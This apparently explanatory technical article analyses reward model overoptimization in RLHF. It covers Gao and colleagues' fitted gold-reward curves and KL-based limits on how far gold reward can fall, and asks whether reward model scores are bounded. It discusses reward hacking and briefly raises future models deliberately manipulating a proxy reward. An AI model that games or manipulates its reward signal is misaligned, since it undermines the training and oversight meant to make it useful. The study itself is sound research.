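# Does gold reward have a floor? Bounded reward scales and the far end of overoptimization curves

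## What are gold reward and the curves fitted to it?

Gold reward is the score that a trusted judge, usually a large reward model, gives a language model's answers in an experiment on overoptimization. Overoptimization is the loss of real quality that occurs when training or selection optimizes an imperfect measure of quality too strongly. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To study it, researchers treat the judge's scores as the truth, train a weaker reward model (the proxy) to imitate them, and optimize a language model against the proxy alone. Typically, the gold reward rises at first and later falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

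Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted two short formulas to this rise and fall. Both formulas go to minus infinity as optimization continues, but a gold score cannot, because a finite network computes it from a text of limited length. The fall must therefore stop somewhere, and the formulas don't indicate where.

### Reward models and preferences

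Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer series of training stages. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. They train a reward model on these labels, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer (a "head") that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number.

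The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the labels to the numbers. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 4 means 98%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs.

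This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predicted probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The formula also sets no minimum or maximum score. The scores are on a logit scale, so each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a proxy, and it needs no further training. It draws n answers from the base policy (the language model before optimization) and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead changes the model's weights in many small steps so that answers with high proxy reward become more likely.

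To put both methods on one axis, researchers measure how far the optimized policy has moved from the base policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the optimized policy π, where π₀ is the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of sampling from the base policy until an answer lands in a chosen set, in which case the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Ten nats therefore corresponds to restricting the model to a set of answers that the base policy would hit about once in 22,000 tries.

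For best-of-n the standard expression is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The expression is almost one nat less than log n, the value for sampling only from the top 1/n of the distribution, which the method roughly does. It gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, which is why best-of-n experiments end early.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the standard expression is an upper bound on the true divergence, not its exact value. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time and the true divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the standard expression grows without limit. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability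 of the most likely answer. At n = 60,000, that guarantee is only useful if δ is well below one in ten billion. Long answers probably meet this condition. Very short ones do not, so on prompts with short answers a plotted curve can continue to the right after the policy has stopped changing.

RL can move much further from the base policy because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. It also uses KL divergence less efficiently. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that RL needs roughly ten times as much KL to produce a curve of the same shape. Gao and colleagues concluded from this gap in efficiency that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. KL is still a good axis within one method.

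### The 2022 experiment

Measuring a decline in quality takes many preference labels, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the earlier InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label pairs of answers to the same prompt, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They kept 10,000 for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy in the main runs was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on human demonstrations. They optimized it against each proxy, by best-of-n and by RL, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They also shifted the scores so that the base policy's average is zero.

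Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, they found that mean gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for RL

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In the best-of-n runs, the coefficients α and β both varied smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly logarithmically. In the RL runs, the same α fit all proxy sizes and only β changed. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward fell more gently. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty during RL made training stop earlier along the curve and did not measurably raise the gold reward at a given KL distance.

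The best-of-n formula is better supported than the RL formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) and found that the formula correctly predicted the new results. In the conference version of the paper, they explain that they chose the RL formula after looking at the whole dataset, then fitted its coefficients on part of the data and checked it against the rest. The RL formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

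The curves describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the winner was one about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and it still won out of 1,000. Out of 30,000, the winner was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, the highest in the series.

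### Peaks, zeros and the limit

The best-of-n formula is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where gold reward reaches its maximum of α²/(4β). The curve returns to zero, the level of the base policy, at d = α/β.

The slope of the RL curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). The bracket in the formula equals β there, so the maximum is β·e^(α/β − 1). The curve crosses zero at d = e^(α/β).

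| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at the return to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL at the return to zero, relative to the peak | 4 times | e² ≈ 7.4 times |
| Gold reward at ten times the peak distance | −80 peak heights | −13 peak heights |

The original paper contains an error that readers may copy. In both the original and the conference version, the caption of a plot of predicted maximum gold scores gives the maximum as α/2β. That is the location of the peak, and the maximum itself is α²/4β. Since α is reward per unit of distance and β is reward per unit of distance squared, α/2β is a distance and α²/4β is a reward.

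In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2 (4 nats), which takes about 150 samples. It returns to zero at d = 4 (16 nats), which would take about 24 million samples. At n = 60,000 it would still be 0.66, so an experiment of the size that Gao and colleagues ran would show the peak and only the first third of the descent to zero. The rest of the curve would be extrapolated.

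Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer some theory for the rising part of the curve. They study a model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s and the base policy picks answers without regard to reward. They prove that a policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most s√(2K) in mean gold reward. Since d = √K, this limit is linear in d, which is consistent with the term αd. They also repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The height of the peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Their best-of-n runs ended at n = 8,192, about 8 nats, so they don't go beyond the range of the 2022 data.

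Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in gold reward but don't derive it. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on the proxy would waste part of the effort on noise, but the gold reward would keep rising. It would rise half as fast as the proxy if the gold reward and the noise had equal variance. Their main candidate explanation for the fall is that optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data, and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to this effect and write that in the limit of optimization it results in "an unbounded loss of utility".

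The sentence about unbounded loss is correct as algebra, but as a claim about the scores of an actual gold model it goes beyond anything Gao and colleagues measured. They also advise caution about extrapolating, because future models may become capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and the trends may then break. They do not mention the finite range of a gold score. They left both the sentence about unbounded loss and the advice on extrapolation out of the conference version, where they say only that such manipulation might break the trends.

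*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions and for a family of sampling methods that includes best-of-n, the expected true reward has at most one interior turning point. Both fitted formulas have exactly one. The theorem is compatible with either a floor or a long decline, since a curve can level off after it turns.

### Four meanings of "floor"

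The question "Does gold reward have a floor?" can mean any of four things. The example above can be extended to show them, with the base policy at a mean gold reward of 0 and the peak at 1.

The *scale minimum* is the lowest number that the scoring scale or network can produce. For example, if the arithmetic of the gold network's last layer cannot produce anything below −20, the scale minimum is −20, even if no text gets that score.

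The *lowest attainable score* is the lowest gold reward that any possible text receives. Suppose the worst of all answers within the length limit scores −9. Finding that answer would require a search aimed at the gold model, but optimization against the proxy is aimed at the proxy.

The *end level* is the mean gold reward at the end of the curve, when the proxy is fully optimized. Suppose the text with the highest proxy reward is one phrase repeated up to the length limit, and the gold model gives it −4. Once a policy writes only that text, its mean gold reward is −4, and further optimization won't change it. The end level can't be below the lowest attainable score, which can't be below the scale minimum, but the gaps between them may be large.

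*Apparent flattening* is a levelling-off caused by the scale of the plot rather than by the texts. Suppose someone plots the same answers by win rate, the share of comparisons won against a fixed opponent whose score is 0. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a fall in gold reward from 0 to −1 lowers the win rate from 50% to 27%. A fall from −3 to −4 is the same size on the logit scale but lowers the win rate only from 4.7% to 1.8%. The win-rate curve therefore seems to reach its bottom near −3, while the gold reward is still falling as fast as before.

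## At what point do the fitted formulas become impossible?

A fitted formula becomes impossible where it predicts a lower mean gold reward than any policy at that distance d from the base policy could have. Both formulas reach such a point, whatever the lowest score the gold model can give. The base policy rarely writes very bad answers, so a policy that has moved only a limited distance from it can't write them all the time. If low scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution, mean gold reward can fall by at most a fixed multiple of d. The best-of-n formula falls like d² and the RL formula like d log d, so each eventually predicts a larger fall than is possible.

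The calculations below measure gold scores in standard deviations, as Gao and colleagues did. They set the base policy's average to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of −4 is four standard deviations below that average.

### The lowest of n samples

Best-of-n returns one of the n answers it drew, so the gold score of that answer can't be below the lowest gold score among the n. The mean gold reward of best-of-n is therefore at least the expected minimum of n gold scores, for any proxy and any distribution of scores. It would equal this bound only if, in every set of n answers, the answer with the highest proxy reward also had the lowest gold reward.

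For n independent standard normal scores, the expected minimum is the negative of the expected maximum, because the distribution is symmetric around zero. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-n more cautious, uses the classical result that this expected maximum is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that value as n grows. The paper uses the result to limit how much any method of choosing among n answers can gain, and by symmetry the same limit applies to how much a method can lose.

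The upper half of that result has a short proof. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be normal scores with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any s > 0,

e^(s·E[max X]) ≤ E[e^(s·max X)] ≤ n·e^(s²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[max X] ≤ (log n)/s + sσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 log n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log n). The scores need not be independent, as Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values*.

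At n = 60,000 the expression √(2 log n) is 4.69, but the true average is smaller because the convergence is slow. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069·log(log n) + 0.942)⁴ for n up to 100 million, which yields 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 4.28 for n = 60,000. If gold scores were normal, the mean gold reward in the largest best-of-n run of 2022 could not have been below about −4.3. Using 100 million samples would lower the limit only to −5.7.

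An experimenter who keeps all the gold scores doesn't need to assume they are normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues, for example, drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 evaluation prompts. The lowest gold score in each prompt's pool, averaged over the prompts, is a strict lower limit for any best-of-n curve computed from those pools. If the scores were normally distributed, this limit would be near −3.8.

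### A limit for any policy at a given KL divergence

RL doesn't choose from a fixed set of samples, so it needs a different argument, one that holds for every policy at a given KL divergence. The argument depends on how quickly low scores become rare under the base policy. Let m be the base policy's mean gold reward, and let E₀ denote an average over its answers. The gold scores are *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if, for every number λ,

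E₀[e^(λ(r − m))] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2).

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. For other distributions, it means the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, in the sense that the probability of a score more than t below the mean is at most e^(−t²/(2σ²)).

Under this condition, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that for every policy π

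|E_π[r] − E₀[r]| ≤ σ√(2·KL) = √2·σ·d.

Mroueh's corollary for RL and best-of-n and the written-out proof are both about gains, as is the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved for normally distributed rewards. But the inequality applies equally to losses, as the absolute value indicates, because if r is sub-Gaussian, −r is too, with the same σ.

The proof for losses starts from a general fact about KL divergence, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function h of the answer for which the last average is finite,

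E_π[h] ≤ KL + log E₀[e^h].

It holds because the right side minus the left side is itself a KL divergence (between π and the base policy reweighted by e^h), and KL divergences are never negative. Now set h = λ(m − r) with λ > 0, so that h is large for bad answers. By the sub-Gaussian condition, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives

m − E_π[r] ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

The left side is the fall in mean gold reward. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(KL/2) and sum to σ√(2·KL).

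For normal scores, this limit cannot be tightened in general, because reweighting the base policy by e^(−λr) reaches it. The mean then falls by λσ² at a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2. But that reweighting targets the gold score directly, and a policy optimized against a proxy will probably keep a mean gold score far above the limit.

The sub-Gaussian limit also covers best-of-n. At n = 60,000 the limit is −4.47, slightly weaker than the −4.28 from taking the lowest of n samples. Beirami and colleagues proved that the standard KL expression for best-of-n can overstate the true divergence, but this only makes the limit weaker than necessary.

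### A limit for scores in an interval

Suppose instead that all gold scores lie in an interval of width w. Then no assumption about tails is necessary. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. It lies between 0 and 1, and the two mean scores can differ by at most w times this distance. Pinsker's inequality says that the distance is at most √(KL/2). The fall in mean gold reward is therefore at most

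w√(KL/2) ≈ 0.71·w·d.

Mroueh gives an equivalent limit for scores between −M and M, but considers a bounded reward unrealistic because reward models usually end in a linear layer.

The Pinsker limit is the sub-Gaussian limit with the worst-case σ. Hoeffding's lemma shows that any score confined to an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian with σ = w/2, and putting this value into σ√(2·KL) gives w√(KL/2). The Pinsker limit is very loose when typical scores occupy only a small part of the interval. On a scale from −20 to 20, it allows a fall of 28 points per unit of d, whereas the sub-Gaussian limit allows 1.4 if the scores are close to normal with a standard deviation of 1.

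The Pinsker limit also stops being informative at 2 nats, where it equals the full width of the interval. For best-of-n, Mroueh derives a direct bound on the total variation distance, which is 0.70 at n = 10 and 0.95 at n = 100. Beyond about 100 samples, then, the only real restriction the interval imposes is its lower end.

Researchers have fitted the RL formula on a bounded scale too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It has no gold reward model, so it uses win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well. A win rate can't go below 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the win rate starts at 50% and changes by d(α − β log d)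 with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. It peaks at 77%, and even if the formula fits well around that peak, it gives negative win rates beyond d = 11.4 (131 nats).

### Where the curves cross the limits

To find where a formula crosses the sub-Gaussian limit, set it equal to −√2·σ·d and divide by d. For best-of-n this gives α − βd = −√2·σ, so the crossing is at

d = (α + √2·σ)/β.

For RL it is at

d = e^((α + √2·σ)/β).

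The table gives the results for two invented curves with σ = 1. It also shows where each curve would cross a fixed floor of −5, which puts the lowest attainable score five standard deviations below the base policy's mean.

| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.5 | RL, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | d = 1 (1 nat) | d = 4.5 (20 nats) |
| Return to the base policy's level | d = 2 (4 nats) | d = 12.2 (148 nats) |
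| Crosses a floor of −5 | d = 4.3 (19 nats) | d = 21.7 (470 nats) |
| Crosses the sub-Gaussian limit | d = 4.8 (23 nats) | d = 418 (175,000 nats) |

The best-of-n curve becomes impossible fairly soon on this axis, at about 23 nats, but getting that far would take about 36 billion samples. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest-of-n limit is slightly stricter, and the curve crosses it near d = 4.75, or 17 billion samples. At n = 60,000, the formula predicts a mean gold reward of −1.8, well above the limit of −4.3, so an experiment of that size could not have shown a conflict between the curve and the limit.

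The sub-Gaussian limit is irrelevant in practice for the RL curve. At d = 418 the formula predicts a gold reward of −591, but the divergence there is about 175,000 nats, more than a policy could reach with answers of ordinary length. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso searched for high-reward sequences of 133 tokens, and the best one they found had a log-probability of −1,340 under the base model. A policy that always wrote it would be 1,340 nats from the base model, or about 10 nats per token. At this rate, 175,000 nats would take more than 17,000 tokens. If gold reward had a floor of −5, the curve would reach it at a much smaller divergence.

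The point where the RL curve crosses the sub-Gaussian limit is also very sensitive to β, because β is in the exponent. The crossing is at d = 125 with β = 0.5 and at about d = 3,100 with β = 0.3, so a small error in a fitted β makes this calculation nearly useless. The same change in β moves the crossing with the floor of −5 only from d = 14.6 to 41.8, about a factor of three.

The same inequality rules out the beginning of the RL curve. Below d = 0.36 (0.13 nats), the example formula predicts a gain larger than √2·d, which no policy can achieve with σ = 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the formula fails near zero, and the inequality shows where it does so in this example. Neither of their alternative forms for RL would have fixed the far end. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would move the crossing only from 418 to 417, and the power law d(α − βd^γ) also falls faster than any straight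 line.

A theoretical argument for the d² term has the same problem. Mroueh derives an upper limit on gold reward under RL that resembles the best-of-n formula. The limit is σ√(2·KL) minus δ times a second KL divergence, that of a policy optimized for the gold reward itself. The derivation assumes that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount that grows with the divergence at a rate of at least δ. If the two divergences are equal and σ = 1 for both rewards, this upper limit falls below the sub-Gaussian lower limit at d = 2√2/δ, which is 5.7 for δ = 0.5. Beyond that point the overestimation can't keep growing at the assumed rate.

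### How much depends on the tail

The crossing points above assume that very low gold scores are as rare as in a normal distribution with σ = 1. If the lower tail is closer to exponential, the limit is much weaker. Mroueh covers this case with *sub-gamma* scores, which have an extra scale parameter c. The largest possible fall is then

√2·σ·d + c·d².

This limit grows as fast as the best-of-n formula falls. With c = 0.25, the example best-of-n curve crosses it at d = 9.7 (93 nats) instead of 4.8, and with c at or above β = 0.5, it never crosses. For instance, if gold scores follow a flipped exponential distribution, with its long tail on the low side and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of n samples averages about −(d² + 0.6), and the curve d − 0.5d² stays above that at every distance. The example RL curve doesn't cross the limit even with c = 0.25.

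With still heavier tails, KL divergence doesn't limit how far the mean can move. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. They prove that a policy can then raise the mean by any amount at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, and the same proof works for lowering the mean if the lower tail is heavy. The policy only has to make extremely bad answers slightly more common. Suppose the base policy scores below −t with probability 1/t³ for large t. A policy that scores −10,000 or worse on 0.05% of its answers lowers its mean by about 5 or more, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. On a gold curve, this would appear as a steep drop at the left edge. For light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that a finite KL divergence allows only a finite shift in the mean, and the reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed.

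As Kwa and colleagues point out, no gold score distribution is strictly heavy-tailed, because scores on texts of limited length are bounded. By Hoeffding's lemma, bounded scores are sub-Gaussian with some σ, so both formulas must fail at some distance. How large σ is remains an open question. Scores can follow an exponential or heavier tail over the whole range that an experiment covers and stop doing so only far beyond it.

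The standard deviation is never larger than σ, but it can be much smaller, because rare and very bad answers barely affect it. Suppose the base policy writes a text once in a million answers and the gold model gives it −20. This adds only 0.0004 to the variance. But a policy that always writes that text is just 13.8 nats from the base policy and has a mean gold reward of −20, so σ must be at least 20/√(2 × 13.8), or 3.8, for the inequality to hold. The best-of-n example would then cross the limit no earlier than d = 12.8 (163 nats). If the same text had a log-probability of −1,340, σ would only need to be at least 0.4. So the texts that weaken the limit are both very bad and not too improbable under the base policy.

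### Averaging over prompts

These arguments use the score distribution of a single prompt, but gold curves average over many prompts. The proof still works if we average over prompts before choosing λ. The average fall is then at most the average KL divergence divided by λ, plus λ/2 times the average of σ². Choosing the best λ gives the same limit as before, with σ replaced by the root mean square of the prompts' individual values. This limit holds even if a policy concentrates its divergence on the prompts with the widest spread of scores.

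The limit depends only on how much scores vary among answers to the same prompt, because the optimizer can't change which prompts it receives. A standard deviation taken over answers to many prompts also includes differences between prompts, since some questions get low scores whatever the answer. If those differences made up half the total variance and the scores within each prompt were normally distributed, σ would be 0.71 instead of 1. The best-of-n example would then cross the limit at d = 4.0 (16 nats) instead of 4.8, and the RL example at d = 148 instead of 418.

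A few unusual prompts can have the opposite effect. If 99% of prompts have σ = 1 and the other 1% have σ = 10, the average of σ² doubles to about 2, and the best-of-n crossing moves out to d = 6.0 (36 nats). That 1% could also cause much of the fall in the average curve, while gold reward on the other prompts hardly changed.

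## Is a gold reward model's output really bounded?

Every gold reward model that runs on a computer has a lowest possible output. For the usual kind, a language model with a linear head, this scale minimum is probably far below any score that experimenters see. For judges that grade on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10 or pass/fail, it is much closer to the scores they see.

Published work disagrees on whether to treat rewards as bounded. Mroueh calls reward models "unbounded by construction", but assumes rewards between −M and M for one result. That result gives an upper limit on how much best-of-n differs from the best policy with the same KL budget. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) assumes rewards between 0 and a maximum, and derives a limit, proportional to that maximum, on how far the aligned policy can move from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues treat all scores as bounded because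 texts have limited length.

### The finite-input argument

The head of a reward model is typically a linear projection, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. The score is w·h + b, where h is the network's final hidden state, w is the vector of the head's weights, and b is an optional constant. If h could be any vector, the score would have no minimum, and Mroueh's statement is correct in this sense. But the gold model only applies the head to vectors that the rest of the network computes from a text, and there are finitely many texts.

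The Qwen3 language models have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a context of 40,960 tokens, according to *Qwen3 Implementation from Scratch*, a tutorial for the neural-network library Lux.jl. That allows about 10^212,000 different inputs. If the computation is deterministic, each input has one score, and because the number of inputs is finite, there is a lowest score.

This argument rules out a gold reward of minus infinity, but it doesn't show where the minimum lies. The minimum could be −10^30, for example. Kwa and colleagues therefore still allow for "effectively heavy-tailed" rewards. A useful limit has to come from the network itself.

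### The limit from the normalization layer

According to Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), virtually all widely used language models rescale the last hidden vector to a nearly fixed length before the final linear layer. Their paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, uses this to identify which model produced an output. The rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, which the linear layer stretches and rotates, so the model's outputs lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. A reward model has one output instead of one per vocabulary token, so its ellipse is a bounded interval.

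The common version of this step, RMS normalization, divides a vector x of width m by the root mean square of its entries:

u = x / √(ε + mean(x²)).

The length of u would be exactly √m, but the small constant ε that prevents division by zero makes it slightly shorter. The layer then multiplies each entry of u by a learned gain γ, so the score is w·(γ⊙u) + b, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Moving the gain into the head gives v·u + b with v = γ⊙w. *Qwen3-8B-FlashNorm*, a modified copy of a Qwen3 model, applies the same rearrangement throughout the network and is mathematically equivalent to the original.

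By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product v·u can't exceed the product of the two lengths. Hence

|score − b| ≤ √m · ‖v‖.

Some models use layer normalization instead, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and usually adds a learned vector at the end. The added vector shifts the center of the interval but doesn't widen it. The output of a head with several layers is also bounded if the head is continuous, because its input stays within a ball of fixed size.

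Qwen3 is a convenient example because Aouad and colleagues built their proxies from it. The Lux.jl code applies RMS normalization just before the output layer and sets the width of the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1,024. Qwen, the developer, lists the same width for its embedding model of that size. Hugging Face's *Qwen3* documentation gives a default standard deviation of 0.02 for initial weights. It also describes a classification version of the model that outputs a single regression score when it has only one label.

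If the gain is 1 and the head weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, ‖v‖ is about 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64, so the score must lie within 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20.5 of zero. For weights of the same size, the limit is proportional to the width. It would be about ±82 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which is 4,096 wide, and about ±164 at 8,192, the width of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model behind Aouad and colleagues' gold model.

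These figures are illustrative, since a pretrained model's gains need not be 1 and training changes the head, but a short training run may not change it much. Aouad and colleagues trained their proxies on at most 300,000 comparisons in batches of 600, which is 500 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Their optimizer, AdamW, usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so each weight would move by at most roughly 0.005 in total. If the head started as in the example, its limit could grow from 20.5 to about 26. For a published gold model, anyone can calculate the limit exactly from γ and w in the model's files.

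### Why scores stay far from this limit

The score reaches −20.5 only if the hidden vector points exactly opposite to v. Taking b as zero, the score is √m·‖v‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/32, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.64 and the limit is 32 standard deviations from the mean.

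Training makes the hidden vectors vary more along v, which is how the model separates good answers from bad ones. If the scores of ordinary answers then had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2, the limit would be about 10 standard deviations from the average. A score of −10 would still need a cosine of −0.49, with about 24% of the vector's squared length along one direction out of 1,024. Some text may produce such a vector, but the Cauchy–Schwarz limit doesn't guarantee it. The lowest attainable score could be anywhere between the limit and the lowest score anyone has found.

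The search by Kwa and colleagues suggests that extremely high scores are hard to reach. The best sequence they found for a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored only 2.2. They did not search for the lowest scores.

### Weak training signals at large margins

A gold model's scores for very bad text also depend on its training. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Its derivative with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ), and the size of this derivative determines how strongly training on the pair pushes the two scores apart.

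| Margin Δ | Predicted probability of the label | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

About 11,000 pairs with a margin of 10 contribute as much to the gradient as one pair with a margin of 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this effect as a built-in focus on hard examples. *ENCORE* (2025), a paper on reward models for safety, notes that the loss is near zero once a prediction is correct and confident.

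Suppose a gold model scores a good answer at 4 and both a garbled answer and an even worse text at −6. Training on a comparison between the worse text and the good answer barely changes the worse text's score, because the margin is already 10. Training on a comparison between the two bad texts would have a strong effect, with a gradient of 0.5, but preference datasets rarely contain such pairs, because their texts mostly come from models that seldom write either one. The gold model may therefore never learn which of the two is worse.

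The labels also don't record how much better one answer is. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes the standard loss for treating all pairs alike, however much the answers differ in quality, and argues that a reward model should learn the size of that difference as well as the order.

None of this sets a hard limit, because the gradient never reaches zero. If a pair's label is always the same, a larger margin always lowers the loss a little. In a simplified model where gradient descent adjusts the margin directly, the margin grows like the logarithm of training time, so each extra point takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this growth as a problem, describing preference probabilities that converge to 1, and adds a regularization term that places the optimum at a finite margin.

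Noisy labels have a similar effect even without regularization. If annotators choose the wrong answer in 2% of obvious cases, the best-fitting margin is log(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.9. A margin of 10 would correspond to one reversed label in about 22,000, and few datasets are large enough to measure a rate that low. Training a gold model on human labels therefore does little to push its scores for obviously bad answers more than a few points below its scores for good ones, provided that the answers resemble its training data.

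Typical differences are even smaller. When Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from their gold model's scores using the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. If all pairs had the same gap in gold reward, a gap of about 0.7 would produce that rate. We can learn a lot from comparisons like these about gaps of around one point, but almost nothing about whether a degenerate text should score −5 or −15. For text unlike anything in its training data, the gold model extrapolates, and its score could be anywhere within the architectural limit.

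### Judges with a built-in minimum

Other gold judges have a scale minimum by design. A language model that grades answers from 1 to 10 can't give less than 1. A rubric score that measures the share of criteria satisfied can't fall below 0, although one with penalty points can. If the final score is a weighted sum of bounded scores with positive weights, its minimum is the same weighted sum of their minimums.

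Developers can also design a network so that its output stays within a fixed range. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a value model that predicts the final reward of a partly finished chain of reasoning. Its sigmoid output is rescaled to lie between two chosen numbers. The model's developers also tried a tanh output and a linear layer with clipping, and they report that sigmoid and tanh outputs push values toward the ends of the range. A sigmoid approaches its minimum without reaching it, while clipping gives every raw value below the minimum the same score, which hides any further decline.

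It is less clear whether output is bounded when a reward model predicts rated attributes. HelpSteer2, the public dataset that *reWordBench* (2025) used to train its reward models, contains human ratings from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a head that predicts several attributes alongside a Bradley–Terry head on the same network. Squared-error training on ratings discourages predictions outside the rating scale, because the penalty grows with the size of the error. But if the head is linear and nobody clips its output, it can still give −3 to a text unlike those in the training data.

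Win rates have a minimum of 0. *reWordBench* uses them to compare answers optimized with different reward models, with a language model as the judge. Pairwise comparisons can also produce scores without a fixed range. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a judge compare attempts at a software task in pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry score to each attempt, re-centering the scores as it goes. An attempt that lost every comparison would ordinarily score minus infinity, but a penalty on the squared scores prevents this. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of squares and each comparison has weight 1, an attempt with five comparisons can't score below −5/λ. This limit comes from the fitting procedure and changes with λ.

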